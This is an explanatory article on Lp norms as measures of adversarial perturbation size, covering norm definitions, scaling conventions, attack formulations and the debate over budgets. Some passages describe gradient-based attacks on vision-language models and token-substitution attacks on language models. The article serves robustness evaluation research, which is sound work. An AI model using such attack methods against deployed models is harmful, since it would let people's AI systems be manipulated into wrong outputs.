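# Lp norms as measures of adversarial perturbation size

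## What Lp norms measure and how attacks use them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Usually the input is a photograph and the model is an image classifier, a neural network that picks one label from a fixed list. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier now labels a vehicle, for example, as an ostrich. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. *Adversarial Examples* by Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) traces deliberate attacks on classifiers back to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the text of the emails. Those early attackers could rewrite an entire message, but later work required the change to be as small as possible.

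To run an attack or compare two attacks, researchers need to define what counts as a "small" change. The usual measure is an Lp norm, a formula that turns the whole change, often thousands of pixel differences, into a single number. Different Lp norms can rank the same changes differently, so a faint haze over the whole image may be small by one norm and large by another.

### Four ways to measure one change

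Treat the original image as a list of numbers x, with one number per pixel in a greyscale picture and three (red, green, blue) per pixel in a colour one. The changed image x′ is a list of the same length. The perturbation is the difference, δ = x′ − x, and it has n entries. For any p of 1 or more, the Lp norm of δ is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Raising p gives large entries more weight relative to small ones. Work on adversarial examples mostly uses four measures:

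- L1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|, the total amount of change.
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) length.
- L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, which is where the general formula ends up as p grows without limit.
- L0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of entries that are not zero.

A four-pixel greyscale image could be perturbed by adding 0.1 to every pixel or by adding 0.4 to only one.

| Measure | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) |
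|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4 | 1 |
| L1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| L2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| L∞ | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The two changes have the same L1 norm because the total change is the same. The spread-out change is smaller in L2 and L∞ but four times larger in L0. An attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.1 can therefore make the spread-out change but not the concentrated one, while an attacker limited to one pixel can make only the concentrated change.

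L0 is called a norm by custom, but it does not scale with the vector as a true norm must. Doubling every entry of (0.4, 0, 0, 0) doubles its L1, L2 and L∞ sizes, but the count of changed entries stays at 1. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) therefore write "(pseudo) norm" in *σ-zero*, and they note that finding the smallest L0 perturbation is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. L0 also counts every change equally, however small. The perturbation (0.4, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001) has an L0 size of 4, although most people would say that it changes one pixel. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a looser notion of sparsity for this reason, which ignores tiny changes.

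With four pixels the measures differ by a factor of two or four, but in real images the gap is much wider. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so δ has 3,072 entries. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the customary limits for this dataset, which are 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If an attack shifts every entry by the full 8/255, its L2 size is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the L2 limit. Its L1 size is about 96, eight times the L1 limit. Changing a single entry by 0.5 stays within the L2 and L1 limits but is about sixteen times the L∞ limit. The L∞ limit is therefore neither stricter nor looser than the other two overall, and a robustness figure can't be interpreted unless its norm is given.

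### Why published sizes are hard to compare

Two papers that use the same norm can still report sizes on different scales, most often because they use different pixel ranges. Image files store each channel as a whole number from 0 to 255, while most attack code rescales to the range 0 to 1. This divides L1, L2 and L∞ sizes by 255 but leaves L0 unchanged. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) state that switching a greyscale pixel from full-on to full-off is a change of 1.0, not 255.

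Preprocessing can add further scales. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports three L∞ limits, each on a different scale. The limit was 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixels from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.1, after preprocessing that gave the data a standard deviation of about 0.5. For GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, it was 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after the network's own conversion stretched it. On the plain 0-to-1 scale, that step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Comparing the CIFAR-10 limit with a modern 8/255 requires undoing the preprocessing first.

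The formula sometimes differs slightly. Szegedy and colleagues divided the sum of squares by the number of pixels before taking the root, so their "distortion" is a per-pixel average. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of pixels gives the L2 size. For a digit image with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, that factor is 28, so a reported distortion of 0.058 is an L2 perturbation of about 1.6.

The L0 size of a perturbation depends on whether one counts pixels or colour channels. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once, whichever of its colours has changed, because they see no meaningful threat in an attacker who can alter one colour plane but not another. Cinà and colleagues let their attack alter each channel independently, so it can change 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels. Changing ten pixels in all three channels gives an L0 size of 10 if one counts pixels and 30 if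 one counts channels.

Rounding matters most for very small perturbations. Attacks compute with real numbers, but an 8-bit file has only 256 levels, so on the 0-to-1 scale any entry smaller than about 0.002 (half a step) is lost when the image is saved. Carlini and Wagner found that this rarely affects a fast L∞ attack with a limit of 0.1, but their own attacks made much smaller changes, so they could not ignore it. They computed each adversarial image in real numbers, rounded it, and adjusted one pixel value at a time where rounding had weakened the attack. They say earlier work had largely ignored rounding. A paper that ignores it may report distances that no ordinary image file could reproduce.

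Finally, the box constraint requires every changed pixel to stay in the valid range, so 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i. A pixel at 0.95 can increase by at most 0.05, even if the norm would permit more. The simplest way to enforce the constraint is clipping, which sets any value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0. On MNIST, where nearly every pixel is either black or white, clipping cancels about half of the possible changes, because black pixels can only brighten and white pixels can only darken. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a widely known attack toolkit, describes clipping as a user-configurable option. An attack that runs without clipping may reach points that are not valid images, and will look stronger than it is.

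### The two problems an attack can solve

With a norm and its conventions settled, an attacker can ask two different questions about an image x with correct label y.

In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker first picks a budget ε, then looks for any δ such that ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, x + δ stays in the box, and the classifier's label for x + δ is not y. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) write the problem this way in *Feature Squeezing* and explain that the norm and ε together are meant to model how close the image must stay to the original to fool a human observer. In practice, most such attacks try to maximize the classifier's error within the budget and then check whether the label has changed.

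A minimum-norm attack sets no limit on the size of the perturbation in advance. The attacker minimises ‖δ‖ₚ, still requiring that the perturbed image be valid and get a wrong label. The resulting norm measures how far the original image is from being misclassified. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats minimum-norm attacks and attacks with a fixed limit as different choices in the same trade-off, because a perturbation that makes the classifier confidently wrong generally has to be larger than one that only just changes its label.

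Both kinds of attack can be used to measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. With a fixed-budget attack, evaluators perturb every test image within budget ε and count those still labeled correctly. Images that the classifier got wrong before the attack count as failures. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance d(x) for each image, which is zero if the image was already misclassified, and the robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε.

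Suppose five images have L2 distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. At ε = 0, robust accuracy is 80%, the same as ordinary accuracy on unaltered images. It is 60% at ε = 0.3 and 40% at ε = 0.5. One set of runs therefore gives the whole robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy at every budget. Many papers report only the median distance, 0.4 here, which is the budget by which half the images are misclassified. A fixed-budget attack gives one point on the curve per run. AutoAttack, a popular bundle of four attacks, reports robust accuracy at one budget. To get a curve from it, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets for each model and join the points with straight lines.

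Both kinds of attack can overestimate a classifier's robustness because their searches are approximate. A returned distance is never below the true minimum and may be well above it, and an image that survives a fixed-budget attack may have survived only because the attack was weak. For example, defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another network, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner later built better attacks that succeeded on every image. Proving that no perturbation within the budget works would give a lower bound on the minimum distance, but that is much harder.

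### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, and this difference affects the reported perturbation sizes. In one configuration of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on handwritten digits, the mean perturbation was 1.94 for the easiest wrong label for each image, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest.

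In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute anything the model's owner could. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) rank weaker attackers below this one in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, down to one with only a collection of inputs and outputs. Researchers usually assume white-box access when measuring robustness because they want to measure the worst case.

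Access to the weights matters mainly because it lets the attacker compute gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which some output of the model changes as each entry of the input changes, so the attacker can use it to choose which pixels to change and in which direction. That output is often calculated from the logits, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities in its final step. An attack might try to shrink the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest other logit until their order reverses.

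### Where each norm came from

Szegedy and colleagues used the L2 norm first, in a targeted minimum-norm problem. They looked for the smallest perturbation in L2 that produces a chosen label while keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. They also showed that size alone does not explain the errors. For one small digit network, perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 brought accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors. A norm measures a perturbation's length but not its direction, which an attacker has to search for.

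Goodfellow and colleagues introduced L∞ a year later, basing their argument for it on the limited precision of stored pixels. Their attack changes every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, it raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

The use of L0 goes back to Papernot and colleagues. They wrote their optimisation problem with an unspecified norm, but their algorithm limits the percentage of the 784 pixels in a digit image that can change, which is effectively an L0 budget. They made the network classify a digit as a chosen different digit in 97.10% of attempts, changing 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. Researchers did not yet use these measures consistently. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), from the same period, describes the gradient-sign attack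 as in effect minimising Euclidean distance (L2), though the limit on each pixel makes it an L∞ attack.

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner built separate attacks for L0, L2 and L∞, which they chose largely because earlier attacks and defences had used them. They did not build one for L1; the elastic-net attack, an early L1 method, followed in 2018. Carlini and Wagner wrote that none of their three norms perfectly matches human judgements of similarity, and added, "we pass no judgement on exactly which distance metric is optimal".

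## Choosing a norm and a budget

Carlini and Wagner left open which norm is best, but anyone who measures a classifier's robustness has to pick one, along with a budget ε. The choice depends on what the budget is for. A security analyst wants it to describe which inputs an attacker can change and by how much. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, would like to test classifiers on every possible image, but having people label each attacked image by hand is slow and expensive. He therefore assumes that an image has the same true class as any labelled image close to it, and he uses the norm to define "close". For this purpose, ε should be as large as possible without changing the true class. He calls it a common misconception that the perturbation must be imperceptible. He also warns that norm budgets are a toy game for basic research and do not model real attackers.

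### What speaks for each norm

An L∞ budget limits each pixel channel separately, so leaving the sky unchanged does not let an attacker change a face by more. Goodfellow's main argument for L∞ is that it stops the attacker from concentrating the change on a few pixels. Erasing or adding a pen stroke in a handwritten digit requires changing some pixels by nearly 1.0, and any L∞ limit well below that rules it out. The weakness of L∞ is that it allows every pixel to change at once, regardless of the pattern the changes form.

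L0 suits an attacker who controls only a few inputs but can set those to any value. Suppose a malware detector reads a program as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests network access. Every altered feature changes by exactly 1, so the L∞ size is 1 whether the attacker alters one feature or five hundred. L0 counts the altered features, but it doesn't measure whether the program still works, which matters most. Goodfellow says that for malware the relevant changes are those that preserve what the code does. A program may run as before with fifty features added, even if deleting one would break it.

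The case for L2 is mostly mathematical. L2 is ordinary distance, so the shortest way across a flat boundary is the perpendicular, and proofs become simpler. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) used L2 to show that a linear classifier withstands random noise far larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. That helps explain why noise did so little harm in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) set up their theory for every norm with p of 2 or more but report only L2 "for simplicity". Simpler proofs are a reason to use L2 in theoretical work, but they aren't evidence that any attacker faces an L2 limit.

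L1 limits the total amount of change, which the attacker can concentrate or spread out. It models an attacker for whom each unit of change takes the same effort. In practice, L1 is often used in place of L0 because a sum of absolute values is much easier to minimise than a count of nonzero entries.

### Images and text given to language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question as input and reply in text. Attacks on their image inputs commonly use L∞, as attacks on image classifiers do. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, search for the image perturbation that makes the correct answer least likely while changing each channel value by at most 4/255 or 8/255. They consider images a bigger security problem than text because pixel values are continuous, unlike discrete text tokens.

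*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) chooses L∞ to keep the perturbation imperceptible. The evidence that it does so is mixed. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tests this directly at 8/255 using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, where 0 means identical. The attacked images averaged 0.067, compared with 0.006 for re-saving an image as a near-lossless JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. A minority of the perturbations were visible on close inspection, and the paper does not claim that they are invisible.

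The visibility of a change also depends on where it falls in the image. *VIP* (2025) describes attacks that protect the content of photographs from vision-language models. An attack with no fixed budget produced better-looking images than one with an L∞ budget of 0.2, or 51/255. The paper attributes this to texture, since a change that disappears in foliage stands out on a plain wall. A single limit for all pixels is therefore too loose in some regions and tighter than necessary in others.

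Text needs a different budget because words are discrete and can't be shifted by a small amount such as 8/255. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) limits the percentage of tokens that may change, using rates such as 5%, 30% and 50%. This is an L0 budget expressed as a share of the text's length. The attack picks that share of positions at random. At each position, it uses the gradient to shortlist the 50 replacement tokens that look most damaging, then tries them on the model. A control swaps random tokens into the same positions, so both versions have the same L0 size and differ only in which tokens they use. The budget doesn't limit how much a replacement changes the meaning.

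Researchers can also attack text after the model has converted each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Embeddings are continuous, so Lp norms apply again. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, explain that a gradient search over embeddings is much faster than a search over discrete tokens, so training a model on attacked inputs takes less compute. They limit the perturbation of each token's embedding to an L2 norm of at most ε. This in effect combines L2 within a token and L∞ across tokens, since every token can change by up to ε. Their argument supports using embeddings, but not choosing L2 over other norms.

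*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) also uses an L2 limit for each token in the small language model GPT-2, set at 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length. A relative budget accounts for differences in embedding scale between models. Other work on embeddings, such as *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025), uses L∞. Its limit is also a percentage, and the perturbation must be small enough that each embedding still maps to its original token.

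*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses L∞ limits of 0.001 to 0.002 on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and compares them with the distances between the model's 30,522 token embeddings. The closest pair is 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. Even the larger limit is only one-fifteenth of the distance between the closest pair, so robustness within these limits gives no assurance that the model is robust to changed words.

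A larger budget would not fix this by itself. A perturbed embedding generally matches no token, as *MixAT* (2025) points out, so nobody could type the attacked input. Fu and Wang partly link the two kinds of attack. For a simplified transformer that solves regression problems, they prove an upper bound on the error under attacks on the original inputs. This bound falls as the embedding budget used in training rises.

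### Converting a budget from one norm to another

For any perturbation δ with n entries, the norms limit each other:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂

The first line follows from the definition of L2. The sum of squares includes the largest entry squared, so ‖δ‖₂ is at least ‖δ‖∞. The sum has n terms, none larger than that square, so ‖δ‖₂ is at most √n‖δ‖∞. In both lines, the left inequality becomes an equality when only one entry changes, and the right one does when all entries change by the same magnitude. If only k entries change, √k can replace √n.

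A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so √n is about 55.4. The table applies the inequalities to the commonly used budgets, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Budget | Change per entry if spread evenly | Largest change to one entry | Largest L1 size | Largest L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 of 12 | 1.0/255 | 1.0 | 12 | 3.46 |
| L2 of 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 27.7 | 0.5 |
| L∞ of 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 |

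In the first row, an L1 budget of 12 would let one entry move by 12, but the box constraint prevents any entry from moving by more than 1. The attacker can instead change twelve channel values by 1 each, enough to cover four whole pixels, and reach an L2 size of √12, or about 3.46. If the attacker spreads the same budget evenly, every channel value changes by about one step of an 8-bit image.

A ball is the set of all perturbations within a budget. The spread-out and single-entry changes in the table show that none of these three balls contains another.

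The inequalities also show what robustness in one norm guarantees in another. A model that resists every L2 perturbation up to 0.5 also resists every L∞ perturbation up to 2.3/255, because they all lie inside the L2 ball. A model that resists every L∞ perturbation up to 8/255 is guaranteed to resist L2 perturbations only up to about 0.031. A model may be more robust than its guarantee, but an evaluator has to test that separately.

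### The dispute over L2 on handwritten digits

Goodfellow argues against L2 using MNIST digits. For each norm, he looked for the closest pair of images showing different digits, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. He then measured a 4 with added random noise, which changes each pixel by at most 0.3 and leaves the digit a 4.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 (closest pair in L0) | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
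| 7 and 9 (closest pair in L1) | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| 4 and 9 (closest pair in L2) | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| 4 and 9 (closest pair in L∞) | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 with random noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

An L2 budget of 4.8, just large enough to include the harmless noise, also includes three of the four changes from one digit to another. An L∞ budget of 0.3 includes the noise and none of the digit changes. The noise figures are consistent with random changes to all 784 pixels. If clipping cancelled half of those changes, the L2 size of the noise would fall to about 3.4, still above 2.83.

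L0 and L1 do worse than L2 in the table, since both make the noise several times larger than any change of digit. Goodfellow accepts that those two norms can do better in other examples and says that he mostly means to discourage L2. Uniform noise also favours L∞, because it spreads the change over the whole image. If the harmless change is instead ten pixels switched fully from black to white, its size is 10 in L0, 10 in L1, 3.16 in L2 and 1.0 in L∞. L0 and L1 now correctly make it smaller than every change of digit, but L∞ does not. Neither does L2, because 3.16 is more than 2.83. L2 is therefore wrong in both examples on these digits, and the two together support Goodfellow's conclusion better than his table alone.

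The reply from Fawzi and colleagues predates this table and answers a lecture that Goodfellow gave in 2015. He showed that an L2 ball of radius 3.96 around a digit could contain both a natural 3 and a natural 7. He then divided 3.96 by √784, or 28, to get 0.14, and showed that an L∞ ball of that radius ruled out such changes from one digit to another. Fawzi and colleagues object that this comparison is unfair to L2. By the inequalities above, the L∞ ball lies inside the L2 ball and fills only a tiny part of it in high dimensions, so the L2 ball was bound to contain more problem images.

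They propose comparing balls of equal volume instead. When n is large, an L∞ ball of radius ε has the same volume as an L2 ball of radius

√(2/(πe)) · √n · ε ≈ 0.48 · √n · ε

In the lecture's example, this means raising the L∞ budget from 0.14 to about 0.3. Fawzi and colleagues concede that L∞ is probably still the better choice for digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. They then construct a case where it is worse, using simple drawings of a basketball, a soccer ball and an umbrella that differ only in pixels that are white in one picture and light grey in another. Any two of the drawings are less than 0.11 apart in L∞, so a budget of 0.11 lets an attacker turn one object into another. The L2 ball of equal volume excludes these changes.

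Their objection to the lecture is right, but it doesn't invalidate the later table, which compares sizes only within each norm. L2 also still does worse than L∞ on the digits after their correction. For 784 pixels, an L∞ ball of radius 0.3 has the same volume as an L2 ball of radius about 4.1. That L2 ball still contains the digit changes at 2.83, 3.21 and 3.82, while the L∞ ball contains none.

Equal volume is a doubtful standard of fairness. The perturbations that redraw a digit are concentrated on a few pixels and occupy almost none of the L2 ball's volume, but an attacker will search for them rather than draw perturbations at random. Only the reply's general conclusion holds up, that the right norm depends on the application, and Goodfellow agrees with it. Arguments from digits and drawings of balls don't settle which norm to use for photographs, because photographs contain both sharp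 strokes and faint differences in shade.

### Where the customary budgets come from

Most published results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, use a few fixed budgets. Scionis and colleagues list these budgets as the reference values for AutoAttack, which RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, also uses for its ranking.

| Dataset | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
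|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

AutoAttack provides no baseline for L0, so that norm has no comparable reference value.

The earliest work had no agreed budgets. Fawzi and colleagues note that Szegedy and colleagues judged their L2 sizes small enough without deriving a threshold. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a change smaller than one step of an 8-bit image should not affect the true class. Strictly applied, this gives an L∞ budget of 1/255. Modern budgets are still counted in these steps, but four or eight steps are well above the precision of the file, so the argument no longer supports them. Fawzi and colleagues described the same gap in 2015, when the budget used for digits was already much larger than the argument allowed.

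They derived their own L2 budget from the data. For each training image, they found the distance to the nearest training image of the opposite class, then averaged these distances and took a tenth of the average. The tenth is a guess, but the rule adjusts to the dataset. The L1 and L2 figures in the table are round numbers that aren't based on a natural unit like the pixel step. Scionis and colleagues call testing at a single ε arbitrary, although they use the customary values themselves to compare their results with AutoAttack's.

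The figures are not consistent across image sizes either. ImageNet photographs usually enter a classifier at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 entries, 49 times as many as in CIFAR-10. If the same faint noise is added to every entry, its L∞ size is the same for both datasets, but for ImageNet its L2 size is 7 times larger and its L1 size 49 times larger. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, however, the customary L∞ budget is halved, the L2 budget rises sixfold and the L1 budget rises by a factor of 3.3. An L1 budget of 40 spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph moves each entry by less than a tenth of an 8-bit step, and rounding would remove the change. The attacker has to concentrate the change in fewer entries, so attacks within this budget are much sparser than those within the L1 budget for CIFAR-10.

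### Matching budgets across norms

If a CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 70% at the customary L2 budget and 50% at the customary L∞ budget, the L2 score may be higher simply because the L2 budget is easier. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 has the same volume as an L2 ball of radius about 0.84, well above the customary 0.5. On ImageNet, an L∞ radius of 4/255 corresponds to an L2 radius of about 2.95, very close to the customary 3.0. The same gap between two scores could therefore mean different things on the two datasets. The customary budgets are useful for comparing a new model with published ones under the same norm, but they give no basis for comparing results across norms.

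A second approach is to raise each norm's budget until a reference model's robust accuracy falls to the same level, such as 50%. For 50%, the budget is the median of the distances that a minimum-norm attack finds. Similarly, within each norm, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets, nine of which were percentiles of the distances that their own attacks had found.

The budgets depend on the reference model. If its developers trained it against L∞ attacks, lowering its accuracy to 50% will take a large L∞ budget, which every other model then faces. The attacks also have to be equally good in every norm, or a weak L1 attack will make the L1 budget too large. Even then, two budgets can lower accuracy by the same amount although only one of them allows an attack to change the digit itself.

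An evaluator can also match budgets by visibility, which suits claims that people will not notice the attack. The evaluator compares the perturbation with ordinary operations such as cropping or JPEG compression, as in the vision-language check above, or asks people whether they notice it. Visibility depends on the image's texture, so budgets that match on average may not match for a given photograph. Goodfellow would object to the goal itself, because an evaluator who wants to know whether the classifier errs on clearly recognisable images has no reason to keep the perturbation invisible.

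For most evaluations, it makes sense to check that the customary budget preserves the true class and then report results at that budget, so that others can compare them. Anyone who claims that a model resists perturbations under one norm better than another should match the two budgets by damage or visibility and state which criterion they used.

### Signs of a poor budget

An evaluator can test for class changes without running a model. If two images with different true labels are no more than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both. An attacker can turn either image into that midpoint, and no classifier can give it both labels. Goodfellow's closest pair in L2 is 2.83 apart, so at any L2 budget of about 1.42 or more, an attacker can make any classifier misclassify at least one of those two digits. His closest pair in L∞ is 0.76 apart, so the corresponding limit is 0.38.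 An L∞ budget of 0.3 passes this test, but this does not prove that every image within the budget keeps its class. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same grey square by setting every pixel to 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues describe how training changes as the budget approaches the size of the difference between classes. In their simplified model, an image consists of several patches, one carrying a class signal of L2 length ‖μ‖ and the rest containing noise, and the attacker may move each patch by up to τ. When τ is small compared with ‖μ‖, training proceeds almost as it would without attacks. At moderate values, the network's attention mechanism stops learning which patch matters, and the model behaves like a linear classifier, which can still generalise well. At large values, the error is high. An attacker with τ equal to ‖μ‖ can delete the signal. A τ that barely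 affects training on a dataset with strong class differences can therefore make a dataset with weak ones impossible to classify reliably.

If every model scores close to zero, the budget is too large to tell them apart, but a single failing model isn't enough to show this. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), the vision-language model LLaVA fails almost completely at 8/255 with its standard image encoder. Versions with encoders trained on attacked images still differ measurably at that budget, so it is useful for comparing defended models, though not undefended ones. The best defended version, DAFT, leads two rivals by 8.0 and 1.8 points on CIDEr, a score for image captions.

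If every model stays near its clean accuracy, the budget is probably too small or the attack too weak. In the extreme case of an L∞ budget below half an 8-bit step, rounding to 8-bit values removes the perturbation and leaves accuracy unchanged.

An easy task can also hide the effect of a budget. When Elimadi trained GPT-2 on attacked embeddings, accuracy on identifying the right name in a sentence stayed at 99.4% or above at every budget. On a second task, choosing a later year, the score was 0.671 without attacks. With half the training weight on attacked inputs, it fell to 0.559 at a 5% budget, 0.500 at 7.5% and 0.442 at 10%.

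Testing at several budgets guards against most of these mistakes and shows whether the models' ranking changes with ε. The vision-language confidence study used 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. It also checked that the largest pixel change equalled the limit in every setting at 8/255. An attack that leaves much of its budget unused may have stopped too early, in which case raising ε will not make the test harder.

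## How the norm shapes the smallest perturbation

The choice of norm also determines what an attack's perturbations look like. This is easiest to see with a linear classifier, where a few lines of algebra give the exact smallest perturbation. Deep networks are not linear, but most white-box attacks approximate them as linear at each small step, so the attacks' update rules use the same algebra.

### Flipping a linear classifier

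A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds a constant b and picks the label from the sign of the total:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = w·x + b

Suppose the score f(x) is a positive number s. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so the attacker needs w·δ = −s to reach the boundary between the two labels. (Crossing it takes slightly more, but the figures below are for reaching it.) Many perturbations satisfy this equation, and the attacker wants the one with the smallest Lp norm.

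Hölder's inequality, a standard result about Lp norms, limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move the score:

|w·δ| ≤ (dual norm of w) × ‖δ‖ₚ

The dual norm of Lp is the Lq norm for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. It is L1 if the attacker's norm is L∞, L2 if it is L2, and L∞ if it is L1. Since |w·δ| has to equal s, no successful perturbation can be smaller than

s / (dual norm of w)

and some perturbation always reaches this value exactly.

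In a linear model with weights w, a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an L∞ limit of ε, no pixel may change by more than ε, so pixel i can lower the score by at most ε|wᵢ|, and all the pixels together by at most ε times the L1 norm of w. Under an L1 limit, the absolute changes may add up to at most ε. The attacker does best by changing only the pixel with the largest absolute weight, which lowers the score by ε times the L∞ norm of w. Under an L2 limit, the best δ points directly against w, because w·δ is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The score then falls by ε times the L2 norm of w. In each case, the largest possible drop is ε times the dual norm of w.

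Suppose a linear classifier with weights (4, −2, 1, 1) gives a four-pixel image a score of 1.2. The L1 norm of the weights is 8, the L2 norm is √22 or about 4.69, and the L∞ norm is 4. The smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero is therefore 1.2/8 = 0.15 when measured in L∞, 1.2/4.69 = 0.256 in L2 and 1.2/4 = 0.3 in L1. In L0 it is one pixel. The table gives the size of each of these perturbations in all four measures.

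| Smallest in | Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.15, 0.15, −0.15, −0.15) | 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| L2 | (−0.218, 0.109, −0.055, −0.055) | 4 | 0.436 | 0.256 | 0.218 |
| L1 | (−0.3, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| L0 | (0, 0.6, 0, 0), among others | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The L∞ solution changes every pixel by the same amount and uses only the sign of each weight. The last two pixels have a quarter of the first pixel's influence but change just as much, because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel. The L2 solution changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. The L1 solution changes only the most influential pixel.

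Under L0, several perturbations tie for smallest. Lowering the first pixel by 0.3, lowering it by 0.5, and raising the second by 0.6 all work, and each changes only one pixel. An L0 attack therefore needs another rule to decide how much to change each pixel it alters.

For any p above 1, the size of the best change to pixel i is proportional to |wᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). At p = 2 the power is 1, so the first pixel changes four times as much as the third. At p = 1.5 the power is 2, and the first pixel changes sixteen times as much. As p falls towards 1, the power grows without limit and the change concentrates on the pixel with the largest weight. As p grows, the power shrinks towards 0 and the changes become equal in size.

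With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary, where its logit equals the correct class's. The score is then the gap between those two logits, and its weights are the differences between the two classes' weights. The norm can change which boundary is nearest. Suppose the example above describes one wrong class, and a second has difference weights (3, 3, 3, 3) and a gap of 1.5. The second class's boundary is 0.125 away in L∞, 0.25 in L2 and 0.5 in L1. It is the nearer boundary in L∞ and L2 but not in L1, so an untargeted attack may produce different wrong labels under different norms.

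### Adding the box constraint

So far the pixels could move freely. Now suppose the image is (0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5) and b is 0.3, which again gives a score of 1.2. The first pixel can fall by only 0.2 before it reaches black, and the second can rise by only 0.5.

| Norm | Minimum without the box | Minimum with the box | Perturbation with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.15 | 0.15 | (−0.15, 0.15, −0.15, −0.15) |
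| L2 | 0.256 | 0.258 | (−0.2, 0.133, −0.067, −0.067) |
| L1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | (−0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) |
| L0 | 1 | 2 | (−0.2, 0.2, 0, 0), among others |

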